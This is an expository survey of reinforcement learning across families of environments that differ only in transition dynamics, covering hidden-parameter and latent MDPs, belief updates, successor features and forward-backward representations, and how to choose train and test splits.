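# Generalising across environments that differ only in transition dynamics

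## What does it mean for environments to differ only in their dynamics?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Much of the theory assumes that the agent is trained and used in a single environment, but many practical problems involve several related ones. A robot may have to swing bats of different lengths and weights, and a doctor may give one drug to patients whose bodies respond to it differently. In such cases the aim and the available actions stay the same, but the consequences of the actions change. Researchers study these problems as families of environments that differ only in their transition dynamics, the rule that determines what happens after each action. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, argued that an agent that has already swung several bats should not have to learn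 the next one from scratch.

### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of one environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R and a transition function T(s'|s,a), which gives the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent starts in a state drawn from a starting distribution. At each step it observes the state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must contain enough information for this to hold. For a thrown ball, it must include velocity as well as position.

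A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the reward that the agent collects over it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) restates this result and then shows how it fails when the state is only partially observable. An agent in a single, fully observable MDP therefore gains nothing from remembering the past or choosing actions at random, but both can matter a great deal when the agent does not know which MDP it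 is in.

### The family

*Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2019) and *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) define the family of environments in the same way. All members share (S, A, R, γ), but each has its own transition function T_d, where d is the context. The context is sampled from a distribution before each episode and stays fixed throughout it. The agent observes the states but not d.

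The context can be a physical quantity such as friction, or a label for a mode of behaviour with no known physical cause. Yang and colleagues also allow the transition dynamics T_d to vary smoothly or abruptly with the context d. For example, a small increase in friction slightly changes a robot's motion, but changing a hidden bit can reverse an action's effect. Similarly, a drug can help some patients and cause serious side effects in others.

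Two different values of d can also produce the same dynamics. If a cart on a frictionless track becomes twice as heavy and its motor twice as strong, it accelerates exactly as it did before. An agent could not tell the two carts apart however much experience it had, and it doesn't need to, because the same policy suits both. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) treats two parameter settings as equivalent when they agree on the properties that matter for the task.

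### Hidden-parameter, contextual and latent MDPs

This set-up has several names in the literature, which carry different assumptions. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris introduced the hidden-parameter MDP (HiP-MDP). Its central assumption is that a small number of quantities, hidden from the agent, fully specify the dynamics. It also assumes that the agent knows when one instance ends and the next begins. Several methods for fast adaptation start from this definition.

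Raskin and Sankur (2014) arrived at a similar model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* because they wanted a single strategy guaranteed to work in every environment on a finite list, with no assumption about how likely each one is. In their example, a treatment guideline must serve two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart by diagnosis, although the patients' reactions during treatment may reveal which population they belong to.

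The contextual MDP is broader. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined it as a function that assigns each context a complete MDP, with its own transitions, rewards and starting distribution. Their example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device, which the website may or may not know. Their analysis covers only a small, known number of hidden contexts with common rewards, which is the family above with a finite set of values for d. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, kept the name but made the context visible, like a patient's laboratory results on admission. With infinitely many possible contexts, their agent can benefit from experience only if similar contexts behave similarly. One of their two settings therefore assumes that, for every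 state and action, the next-state distributions of two contexts differ by at most a constant times the distance between the contexts. The difference between distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) gave the latent MDP its present definition as a finite set of M MDPs, one of which is selected at random at the start of each episode without the agent knowing which. They listed five earlier names for the same model, including "contextual MDP".

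| Name | Contexts | Visible to the agent? | Probabilities over contexts? | What else may vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-parameter MDP (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris) | a few real numbers | no | yes | nothing |
| Multiple-environment MDP (Raskin and Sankur) | finite list | no | no | nothing |
| Contextual MDP (Hallak and colleagues) | any set | either | not required | reward, starting distribution |
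| Contextual MDP with side information (Modi and colleagues) | continuous | yes | not required | reward |
| Latent MDP (Kwon and colleagues) | finite list | no | yes | reward, starting distribution |

Usage has loosened since. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez et al., 2020) lets the hidden parameters affect the reward as well, and gives the extension a new name. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) includes varying rewards in the HiP-MDP itself. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets the hidden parameter change during an episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) applies the broad term "contextual MDP" to a family in which only the dynamics vary. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name alone whether the reward varies or whether the context can change during an episode.

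### What changes when the context is hidden

For any fixed d, the environment is an ordinary MDP. An agent that receives d as an input can follow a context-aware policy, π(a|s,d), and needs no memory. Without d, the agent observes only s, but the full state is the pair (s,d), so the family as a whole is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines contextual MDPs this way, with the added condition that transitions that change the context have probability zero.

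That condition removes much of what makes POMDPs difficult, because the hidden part of the state never changes and the agent has to identify a fixed quantity rather than track a changing one. Raskin and Sankur proved that several problems which no algorithm can solve for POMDPs in general become solvable for their finite lists of environments. Learning a good policy can still take a number of episodes exponential in the number of contexts. Hallak and colleagues had a practical objection to merging the context with the state. The merged process splits into disconnected pieces, one per context, and a learner that treats it as one big MDP fails to use what the pieces have in common.

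A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state alone. A history-dependent policy can use all the states, actions and rewards so far, for instance by means of a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Only a policy with memory can adapt during the episode. When the agent knows the possible transition functions and how likely each context is, it can condense its history into a belief b_t(d), the probability that the context is d given everything up to step t. After each transition, Bayes' rule gives

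b_{t+1}(d) = b_t(d) · T_d(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) / Σ_{d'} b_t(d') · T_{d'}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

The agent multiplies its belief in each context by the probability of the observed next state under that context, then rescales the beliefs so that they sum to 1. Kwon and colleagues also multiply by the probability of the reward, and they weight the initial belief by the probability of the first state. If all members share their reward and starting distribution, these factors are the same for every d and cancel. All the evidence about d then comes from transitions, and a transition that is equally likely in every context leaves the belief unchanged. The belief retains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so the best history-dependent policy needs only s_t and b_t as inputs.

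For a continuous context the sum becomes an integral, which is usually hard to compute. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris avoid this by modelling each change of state as a weighted sum of learned functions plus Gaussian noise, where the hidden context is the set of weights. The belief then stays Gaussian, and each transition adds a term to its precision (the inverse of its covariance). This term depends on the state and the action but not on the outcome, so how precisely the agent can infer the context depends on the states it visits and the actions it takes there.

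### A corridor with reversible keys

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells. The goal is the rightmost cell, 5 steps away. The leftmost cell is also 5 steps away, and an agent that tries to move past it hits a wall and stays where it is. The agent has two actions, A and B. In half of all episodes A moves it right and B moves it left, and in the other half a hidden bit reverses them. The agent can always see which cell it is in, and each step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal.

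If an agent knows the bit, it needs 5 steps. An agent that doesn't know the bit but has memory can press A and see which way it moves. That move has probability 1 under one value of the bit and 0 under the other, so one observation takes the agent's belief from one half to certainty. The agent needs 5 steps in total if A moves it right, and 7 if A moves it left, because it then has 6 still to go. The average is 6 steps.

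An agent without memory does much worse. A deterministic memoryless policy that always presses A reaches the goal in 5 steps in one environment and pushes against the wall forever in the other. Choosing different keys in different cells does not help, because whichever key the policy assigns to the starting cell moves the agent left in one of the two environments every time the agent is there.

A memoryless policy that tosses a fair coin at every step eventually reaches the goal. It takes 2 steps on average to advance one cell to the right from the cell beside the wall, 4 from the next cell, then 6, and so on, because the agent has to undo every step to the left before it can advance. Crossing the five cells from the start to the goal therefore takes 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 20 = 80 steps on average. No other memoryless policy has a lower average over the two environments. The expected time is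 a sum of products of the odds of going left in each cell, and reversing the keys turns each of these odds x into 1/x. Since x + 1/x is at least 2, a bias towards one key adds at least as many expected steps in one environment as it saves in the other.

Lengthening the corridor widens the gap. If the goal is n steps to one side and the last cell is n steps to the other, the agent that knows the bit needs n steps. The agent with memory needs n + 1 on average, and the coin-tosser needs 3n² + n on average. For n = 50, these are 50, 51 and 7,550 steps. Not knowing the context adds one step on average, however long the corridor is. Nearly all of the coin-tosser's extra steps come from its inability to remember what the first step revealed.

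The corridor resembles a test problem from Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, but is simpler. In that problem, the agent crosses a plane towards a goal region, and a hidden bit determines whether "north" moves it up or down and whether "east" moves it right or left. The bit also changes the direction of a wind and the position of a wall. Singh and colleagues had earlier found the same ordering of policies in a problem with two states that look identical to the agent. The right action earns R and the wrong one loses R. The best deterministic memoryless policy earns R once and then loses R at every step, choosing by a fair coin flip averages zero, and an agent that could see the state would earn R every time. Both gaps grow without limit as R increases. However, the hidden state in their problem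 changes as the agent acts, so one observation would not reveal it permanently, whereas in the corridor one observation is enough.

Randomising can help even an agent with memory if the goal is a guarantee for every environment rather than a good average. Always pressing A first takes 5 steps in one corridor and 7 in the other, whereas choosing the first key by coin toss takes an expected 6 steps in both. Raskin and Sankur give an example with a single choice between two actions, where only randomising reaches the target with probability one half in each environment. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the environments swap which action leads to which state.

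### Same reward, same states

Whether the members of a family share a reward depends on how one writes it. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris use R(s,a), which depends only on the state and the action. The 2021 survey uses R(s,a,s'), which may also depend on where the agent lands. The expected reward for an action is then

r_d(s,a) = Σ_{s'} T_d(s'|s,a) · R(s,a,s')

and it changes with d even though R does not. Suppose the corridor paid 1 for entering the goal instead of charging for each step. In the cell next to the goal, key A would then earn 1 in one environment and nothing in the other, under the same rule of payment. Killian and colleagues define their reward as R(s,a), yet their algorithm computes it from the predicted next state. The belief update is unaffected, because a shared R(s,a,s') adds no information about d once the agent has seen s'. But an agent that learns a table of average rewards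 for each state and action will find that the table no longer fits when the dynamics change.

The shared state space needs similar care when the environments are robots with different bodies. Raileanu and colleagues count limb length among the parameters of the dynamics, and *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) lists it as an example of context in a model where every environment has the same state space. This works if the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, because changing the length of a robot's legs doesn't change which entries are on the list. But the same angles then correspond to different foot positions, so a long-legged robot and a short-legged one share a state space only by convention. A robot with an extra leg would need a longer list and would fall outside the family unless the designer padded the shorter lists. If the state were a camera image instead, a single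 image could show how long the legs are, and the context would no longer be hidden.

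## Why is a change in dynamics different from a change in reward?

Environments in a family can also share transition dynamics but differ in reward. Much of the research on transfer in reinforcement learning deals with this case, and its methods often fail when the dynamics change instead. The formula for a policy's value largely explains why.

### Value is linear in the reward but not in the transitions

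The value V(s) of a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. For a fixed policy and a finite number of states, let r be the list of expected rewards, one per state, and let P be the matrix of probabilities that the agent moves from one state to another in one step. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so V = r + γPV. Solving for V gives

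V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

where I is the identity matrix. The reward appears once in each term, but P appears to higher and higher powers, because the agent goes through the transition dynamics again at every step. V is therefore linear in r and nonlinear in P.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a state. After each step it stays there with probability p, and otherwise it moves permanently to a state with no reward. The value of the first state is 1/(1 − γp), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this is 10 for p = 1 and 3.57 for p = 0.8. At p = 0.9, halfway between them, the value is 5.26, well below the midpoint of 6.79. In contrast, the value changes linearly with the reward. With p = 1, rewards of 1 and 0.5 give values of 10 and 5, and a reward of 0.75 gives the midpoint, 7.5.

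This matters for an agent that trains in both environments without knowing which one it is in. If it fits one model to equal numbers of transitions from p = 1 and p = 0.8, the model has p = 0.9 and predicts a value of 5.26. But the context stays fixed for a whole episode, so half of the episodes have a value of 10 and half have a value of 3.57, which averages 6.79. The fitted model describes an environment outside the family, in which the context is redrawn at random at every step.

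### How far an error can move the value

The simulation lemma, the standard bound on such errors, limits how much a policy's value can differ between two environments. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in the form derived here.

If the rewards differ by at most ε for every state and action, the reward the agent receives at each step changes by at most ε. Its total discounted reward therefore changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

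For the transitions, let P̂ and V̂ be the matrix and the values in the second environment, with the same reward. Subtracting V = r + γPV from V̂ = r + γP̂V̂ and rearranging gives

V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V

The factor (P̂ − P)V is the error from a single wrong step. Suppose that for every state and action the two next-state distributions are at most ε apart in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 to 2. The second environment then shifts a probability of at most ε/2 from some next states to others. At worst, it shifts this probability from the most valuable state to the least valuable one. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) accordingly bounds the one-step error by half the range of the value function times the L1 distance. With rewards between 0 and R_max, values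 lie between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so one wrong step costs at most εR_max/(2(1−γ)). The factor γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹ adds up such errors over the whole future and contributes γ/(1−γ). The bound is therefore

|V̂ − V| ≤ γεR_max / (2(1−γ)²)

The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a wrong reward affects only that one reward, while a wrong transition can lose the agent everything it would have earned afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1, cutting the reward by 1% lowers the value from 100 to 99, but cutting p by 1% lowers it to about 50.

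The bound describes the worst case; if the states that gain and lose probability are equally valuable, the error doesn't change the value. The bound is also loose for large errors. In the example, the value at p = 1 exceeds the value at p by γ(1−p)/((1−γ)(1−γp)), and the lemma replaces the factor 1−γp with the smaller 1−γ. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the bound is 0.90 and the true difference is 0.83. At p = 0.8, the bound is 18 and the true difference is 6.43, although the value at p = 1 is only 10. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived a tight bound and showed that the classic one is its best linear approximation for small errors.

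L1 distance is a poor measure for many robots, because if the next state is deterministic and a little more friction shifts it by a millimetre, the L1 distance is 2, its maximum. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures how far apart the two next states are. Reward errors again contribute at most ε/(1−γ), but the term for dynamics errors has an additional factor of 1/(1 − γL_f(1+L_π)), where L_f and L_π measure how strongly the next state and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. The bound holds only if γL_f(1+L_π) is less than 1, because otherwise a small displacement may grow faster than discounting shrinks it.

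### What old experience is still worth

When only the reward changes, an agent can keep its old data. Every recorded transition (s,a,s') could still happen, and if the agent knows the new reward function, it can compute the new reward for each transition. It can then learn a new policy without acting in the environment. When the dynamics change, the recorded s' may be wrong, and correcting it would require the new transition function, which the agent doesn't have. In the corridor with reversible keys, a record of pressing A and moving right is false in the other environment.

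Old data can still help where the training and test environments overlap. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Contextual FB, which uses two classifiers to estimate which environment a transition comes from and adjusts the reward to compensate for the mismatch. However, it has to train new classifiers for every new environment.

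A change in dynamics has the advantage that an agent can detect it from ordinary transitions. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a navigation problem with a hidden wind w and a hidden goal. The agent moves according to s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w, so a single transition reveals the wind exactly. The goal affects only the reward, and one reward from outside the goal area reveals the distance to the goal but not its direction. If all environments share the same reward function, an agent may be able to adapt without observing any rewards at test time, as the method of Yang and colleagues does.

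New dynamics also change which states a fixed policy visits, whereas a new reward changes them only once the agent changes its policy. In the corridor, for example, always pressing A takes the agent to opposite ends in the two environments. After a change in dynamics, the agent may therefore reach states that were rare or absent in training, where its policy and value estimates are least reliable.

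### Successor features and forward–backward representations

Successor features exploit the linearity in the reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as φ(s,a,s')ᵀw, where φ is a list of features of a transition and w gives the worth of each feature. The successor features ψ of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of these features when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

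ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The value of taking a and then following π is Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)ᵀw. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods vary. New prices mean a new w, and one multiplication then re-evaluates every stored policy. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies. They proved that the resulting policy's value is at least that of each stored policy, minus 2ε/(1−γ) if the value estimates are off by up to ε. With exact values, adding another policy therefore never weakens the guarantee.

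The scheme assumes that the environments share their dynamics, because ψ depends on the transitions. In the earlier example, the only feature is being in the paying state, so w = 1 and ψ = 1/(1−γp). Doubling the payment doubles w and leaves ψ correct. Lowering p from 1 to 0.8 leaves w correct, but the stored ψ is still 10 when it should be 3.57. The agent has to learn ψ again, which is a reinforcement-learning problem, whereas fitting w is ordinary regression.

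Forward–backward (FB) representations remove the need to choose features in advance. They rest on the successor measure M^π(s,a,s'), the expected discounted number of future visits to s' after action a in state s. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate it for a whole collection of policies π_z, each with its own label z, which is a vector:

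M^{π_z}(s,a,s') ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s')ρ(s')

Here ρ(s') is the frequency of s' in the training data. F represents the future of a state, and B represents the ways to reach one. Both networks learn from transitions without rewards. Given a new reward r, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over the training data to obtain z and takes the action that maximises F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) use the term "behavioral foundation model" for an agent that learns from reward-free transitions in a given MDP and can then produce approximately optimal policies for many rewards without further learning. These policies still lose some performance on new rewards, because the method ignores any part of the reward that the learned features cannot express. Sikchi and colleagues improved performance by 10–40% by searching for a better z over a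 few tens of episodes. The restriction to a given MDP matters more here, because the successor measure of one transition function is generally wrong for another.

*Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) tested how well methods transfer when a barrier in the environment moves. Two methods that learn a model of single transitions learned the changed task from fewer samples than the original one. Methods that store multi-step predictions transferred less well. A moved barrier changes only a few transitions, but it can change the long-run predictions for many states.

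One response is to treat the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones, as Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021) do in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*. Their method outperformed the baselines they tested. The problem is harder if the dynamics keep changing. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) argues that the features and the successor features must then both keep adapting, which can make learning unstable.

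### Interference between training environments

Training on many environments at once does not solve this problem for FB. Bobrin and colleagues showed why, using small grids in which the door positions vary and the agent sees only its coordinates. When they trained FB on one layout at a time, most policy labels z gave the same right action in a given state. When they trained it on a mixture of layouts, the labels gave conflicting actions, and the resulting policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those it had trained on.

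The cause is the pooling described earlier. If a doorway exists in half of the layouts, the pooled transitions describe a wall that the agent can pass through on half of its attempts. A policy that keeps pushing against the wall will soon get through under the pooled transitions, but will stay stuck permanently in a real layout without the doorway.

Bobrin and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss from acting on the trained representation. One term in the bound is the largest approximation error across the k training environments, which cannot fall as k grows if the network size is fixed. More environments may still help by adding data, which reduces a separate estimation error term.

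The first method, Belief-FB, infers the context. A transformer reads a set of transitions without rewards and condenses them into a dynamics embedding h, trained to help predict next states. F then receives h along with z, while B stays the same for all contexts because giving it h as well made the results worse. The second method, Rotation-FB, also chooses the training labels z from a cone around h, so that policies for different dynamics occupy different regions. In theory, this makes the bound depend on the number of environments in the largest cone instead of on k. However, the proof assumes that each cone has its own parameters, whereas in the trained networks all cones share B.

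The experiments covered mazes with new layouts (Four-Rooms and Pointmass), a simulated four-legged robot in wind (Ant-Wind), and a manipulation scene with varying friction. Ant-Wind used winds from three quarters of the compass for training and the remaining quarter for testing. The manipulation scene used friction values from 0.4 to 1.0 for training and 0.1 to 0.3 for testing. Both splits test extrapolation. Each cell gives the average score in training and in held-out environments.

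| Method | Four-Rooms | Pointmass | Ant-Wind | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| FB with a label for each environment | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

In the second row, an agent that receives the true identity of each training environment does best in training and worst in testing, because a new environment's label contains no information about its dynamics. The learned embeddings contain this information. In Ant-Wind, they lay almost exactly on a circle, at angles that matched the wind direction, and the embeddings of the four held-out winds lay where expected on the same circle.

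These results do not show that the agent can adapt within a single episode, because before each test it received a trajectory that a random policy had collected in the new environment. Performance was poor when this trajectory was shorter than a 100-step episode. Bobrin and colleagues also warn that in more complex environments random exploration may miss the states that distinguish one context from another.

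### Successor features for changing dynamics

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, treat the transitions the same way as the reward. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features f, so that T(s'|s,a) = f(s,a,s')ᵀp, where the weights p are the context. Values are then Q = pᵀτw, where w is the vector of reward weights and the matrix τ plays the role of successor features. When the transitions or the reward change, only p or w, respectively, has to be replaced.

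The nonlinearity in P remains, however, because τ depends on the reference dynamics q under which the agent learned it. If p differs from q, the formula uses the new dynamics for the first step and the old ones after that. In the example with the rewarding state, an agent that learned τ at p = 1 and then moves to p = 0.8 computes a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.2. This is better than the old value of 10 but still far from the true value of 3.57.

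Their main theorem bounds the loss of an agent that picks the best-looking action over a library of stored tasks, each with its own reward weights z and dynamics q:

Q* − Q^π ≤ 2/(1−γ) · [φ_max · min(‖w−z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1−γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖ · max κ/(1−γ)² + ‖w‖ρ]

Here φ_max is the length of the longest reward-feature vector and ρ is the error in the learned τ. κ is an upper limit, across all states and actions, on the L1 distance between the new environment's next-state distribution and a stored environment's. The minimum and the maximum are over the library. If κ is zero throughout, the bound reduces to the one for changes in reward.

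The minimum is small if just one stored task resembles the new one, but the maximum is small only if all of them have dynamics similar to the new task's. The maximum is needed because any stored task can determine the agent's action, including one whose predictions are badly wrong. Adding a task with very different dynamics can therefore weaken the guarantee, which cannot happen when only the reward changes. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.9 and φ_max = ‖w‖ = 1, no value exceeds 10, yet the term with the maximum alone passes 10 once κ reaches about 0.006.

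In Nikulski and colleagues' experiment, the agent performed much better than the bound guarantees. It crosses a grid of 3 × 4 cells, one of them blocked, to reach a cell worth +1 and avoid one worth −1. It moves in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips sideways. They trained it on four combinations of p (0.65 or 0.95) and step cost (0.02 or 0.2) and tested it on 620 combinations, almost all within the training range. The agent received the true p and w, so its policy was context-aware. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, against 86.7% for a version of successor features without a representation of the dynamics. On a grid this small, that difference is less than one cell. A more informative difference is that the baseline's value estimates were accurate only for p slightly below 0.8, the average of its training values, although it had trained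 on the same four environments.

### Latent context learning

Grigsby and colleagues found the same failure in newer methods. In a problem called ColorGrid, they hid both the arrangement of the cells and the reward of each cell. Behavioral foundation models handled new rewards in a single arrangement, but their performance collapsed once training included several arrangements.

Their remedy, Latent Context Learning, is a transformer that updates its estimate of the context at every step, whereas Belief-FB computes h from a trajectory collected beforehand. The transformer is trained without rewards to infer which action led from one state to the next and to predict a learned summary of the next state. A standard behavioral foundation model then treats the estimate as part of the state. In ColorGrid, this restored adaptation across arrangements, and performance in held-out arrangements improved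 as the number of training tasks grew.

They also trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate recorded human movements under random winds and with gravity between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal. They measured performance by the average error in joint positions.

| Training | Error within the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| One setting of wind and gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Many settings | 132.7 | 151.6 |
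| Many settings with Latent Context Learning | 121.5 | 145.9 |

The model in the second row was trained with domain randomization and had some memory, since its input included a short history of observations and actions. Training on many settings raised its error by 13% within the range and lowered it by 22% outside. Latent Context Learning removed about 70% of the increase within the range but reduced the error outside it by only 4%. Most of the benefit under unfamiliar dynamics therefore came from varied training rather than from inferring the context.

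Grigsby and colleagues then combined the method with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt from experience. They trained the combined agent on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies and ground friction, rewarding it only for walking forward. Given new bodies from the same distribution, it could learn from test rewards to crouch or walk backward, which a standard meta-learning agent could not do. In the wind problem, the agent needed more than 20 episodes to adapt to goals in a region that had no training goals. On five held-out manipulation tasks, its success rate stayed near zero. Where the agent succeeded, the rewards were new but the dynamics came from the training distribution.

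### The distinction depends on how the problem is written

Any change in reward can be rewritten as a change in dynamics by adding a variable to the state that records the original reward from the last step, and letting the new reward depend only on that variable. Suppose that the keys in the corridor always work in the same way, but the goal is at the right end in some episodes and at the left end in others. We can add a lamp to the state that lights up when the agent reaches the goal, and give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is on. All environments then have the same reward function, and they differ in where the lamp lights up, which is part of the transition dynamics. The reward now arrives one step later, so we multiply it by 1/γ to correct for the extra discounting.

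The rewritten problem is no harder than the original. Values are still linear in the probability that the lamp lights up, because the lamp doesn't affect where the agent goes next. If the wrong dynamics shift probability between "lamp on" and "lamp off" in the same cell, the two states differ in value by only one reward, so the bound no longer has the extra factor of 1/(1−γ). An agent that knows the lamp's new rule can correct its old records. Otherwise, it can learn the rule only by watching the lamp, that is, from rewards. The difficulties described above therefore come from changes that affect the agent's later movements, whether those changes appear in the reward function or the transition function.

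Some changes in the environment can also be treated as changes in reward. Barreto and colleagues note that w can represent whether a feature is available as well as how desirable it is. If a shop has run out of food, an agent can set the reward for visiting it to zero. This works as long as the shortage doesn't also change where the agent can go, as a locked door would.

ColorGrid falls between the two cases. The agent's true movements and the rewards of the true cells are the same in every arrangement, and only the label that the agent sees for each cell changes. From the agent's point of view, a new arrangement therefore changes both which label follows which and the reward for each label. Grigsby and colleagues use ColorGrid to study a change in transition dynamics, but it does not isolate one.

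## How should the environments be split into training and test sets?

The meaning of a high score in held-out environments depends on how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk and colleagues define a benchmark as a family of environments plus an evaluation protocol, which specifies the training contexts, the test contexts and how much the agent may train. Researchers can therefore build both easy and very hard tests from the same family.

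### Four ways to choose the test contexts

Researchers can draw both sets at random from the same distribution. The score then estimates how well the agent would do in further environments from that distribution, but provides no evidence about any others. The test is more demanding when there are fewer training contexts. If the agent has trained on 1,000 random values of friction, almost any new value will be close to one of them. With 20 values the gaps are wider, and a new draw has a 2 in 21 chance (about 10%) of falling below the smallest training value or above the largest. If gravity also varies independently, the chance that at least one of the two falls outside its training range is about 18%.

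In some benchmarks, a random seed determines the whole environment, so the researcher can choose only how many seeds to train on. Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues listed, 21 used seeds in this way, at least in part, and only one varied only the dynamics. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) offers more control with CARL, a library of standard problems with 145 parameters that a researcher can set directly. About 99% of these parameters affect the dynamics, and 4% affect the reward.

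A researcher who can control the transition dynamics can leave a gap in the training range and test inside it. For example, an agent might train on friction from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, and then be tested at 0.5. If it succeeds at this interpolation, it can cope with intermediate values, but perhaps only because the same actions work in neighbouring environments.

Extrapolation tests use values outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a policy from standard reinforcement learning to act correctly for entirely new values, so success is evidence for whatever extra assumption a method makes about how the dynamics vary. However, an environment outside the range can be easier than those inside it. Benjamins and colleagues varied the time between the agent's actions in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Agents generally did well with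 short intervals, presumably because they could correct the pole more often. Long intervals combined with extreme pole lengths were the hardest. An extrapolation test should therefore go beyond the harder end of the training range, and preferably beyond both ends.

A test can also combine values that the agent has met only separately, to check whether it can combine effects it learned one at a time. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, the training environments vary friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. The agent is then tested with both at 0.5, which they call combinatorial interpolation.

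Their formal definition, however, requires the test context to lie in the convex hull of the training contexts, which is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between its points. Here the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the test at 0.5 and 0.5 falls outside it. A test at 0.8 and 0.8 meets both definitions.

Benjamins and colleagues tried three shapes of training set in CartPole. The first was a full rectangle of pole lengths and action intervals, the second varied either parameter across its range while the other varied only a little, and the third changed only one parameter at a time. They drew 1,000 contexts for training and 1,000 for testing, trained agents with ten random seeds, and ran five episodes per test context. Agents trained on the rectangle did fairly well inside it and in large areas beyond it, but no agent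 handled new combinations reliably, whether or not it received the context as an input.

All these distinctions assume that the values of a parameter have an order. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) covers only continuous parameters for this reason. In the corridor with reversible keys, no value lies between the two settings or beyond them. The same is true of the navigation problem that Yang and colleagues took from Killian and colleagues, where a hidden bit determines the dynamics. Once the agent has trained on both values of the bit, the test contains no held-out environment, though it still measures how well the agent adapts.

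### The same split in different coordinates

Whether a context lies inside the training range also depends on which parameters describe it. If an agent has trained with one cart on a frictionless track, a cart twice as heavy with a motor twice as strong has new values for both mass and motor strength, but it accelerates in the same way as the original.

The circular split of Raileanu and colleagues is harder to classify. They simulated a swimming robot in a current that could flow in 20 directions, 18° apart. They trained on the directions from 18° to 270° and tested on the five from 288° to 360°. The test directions lie in a 108° gap between two training directions, and the middle one, 324°, is 54° from the nearest training directions on either side.

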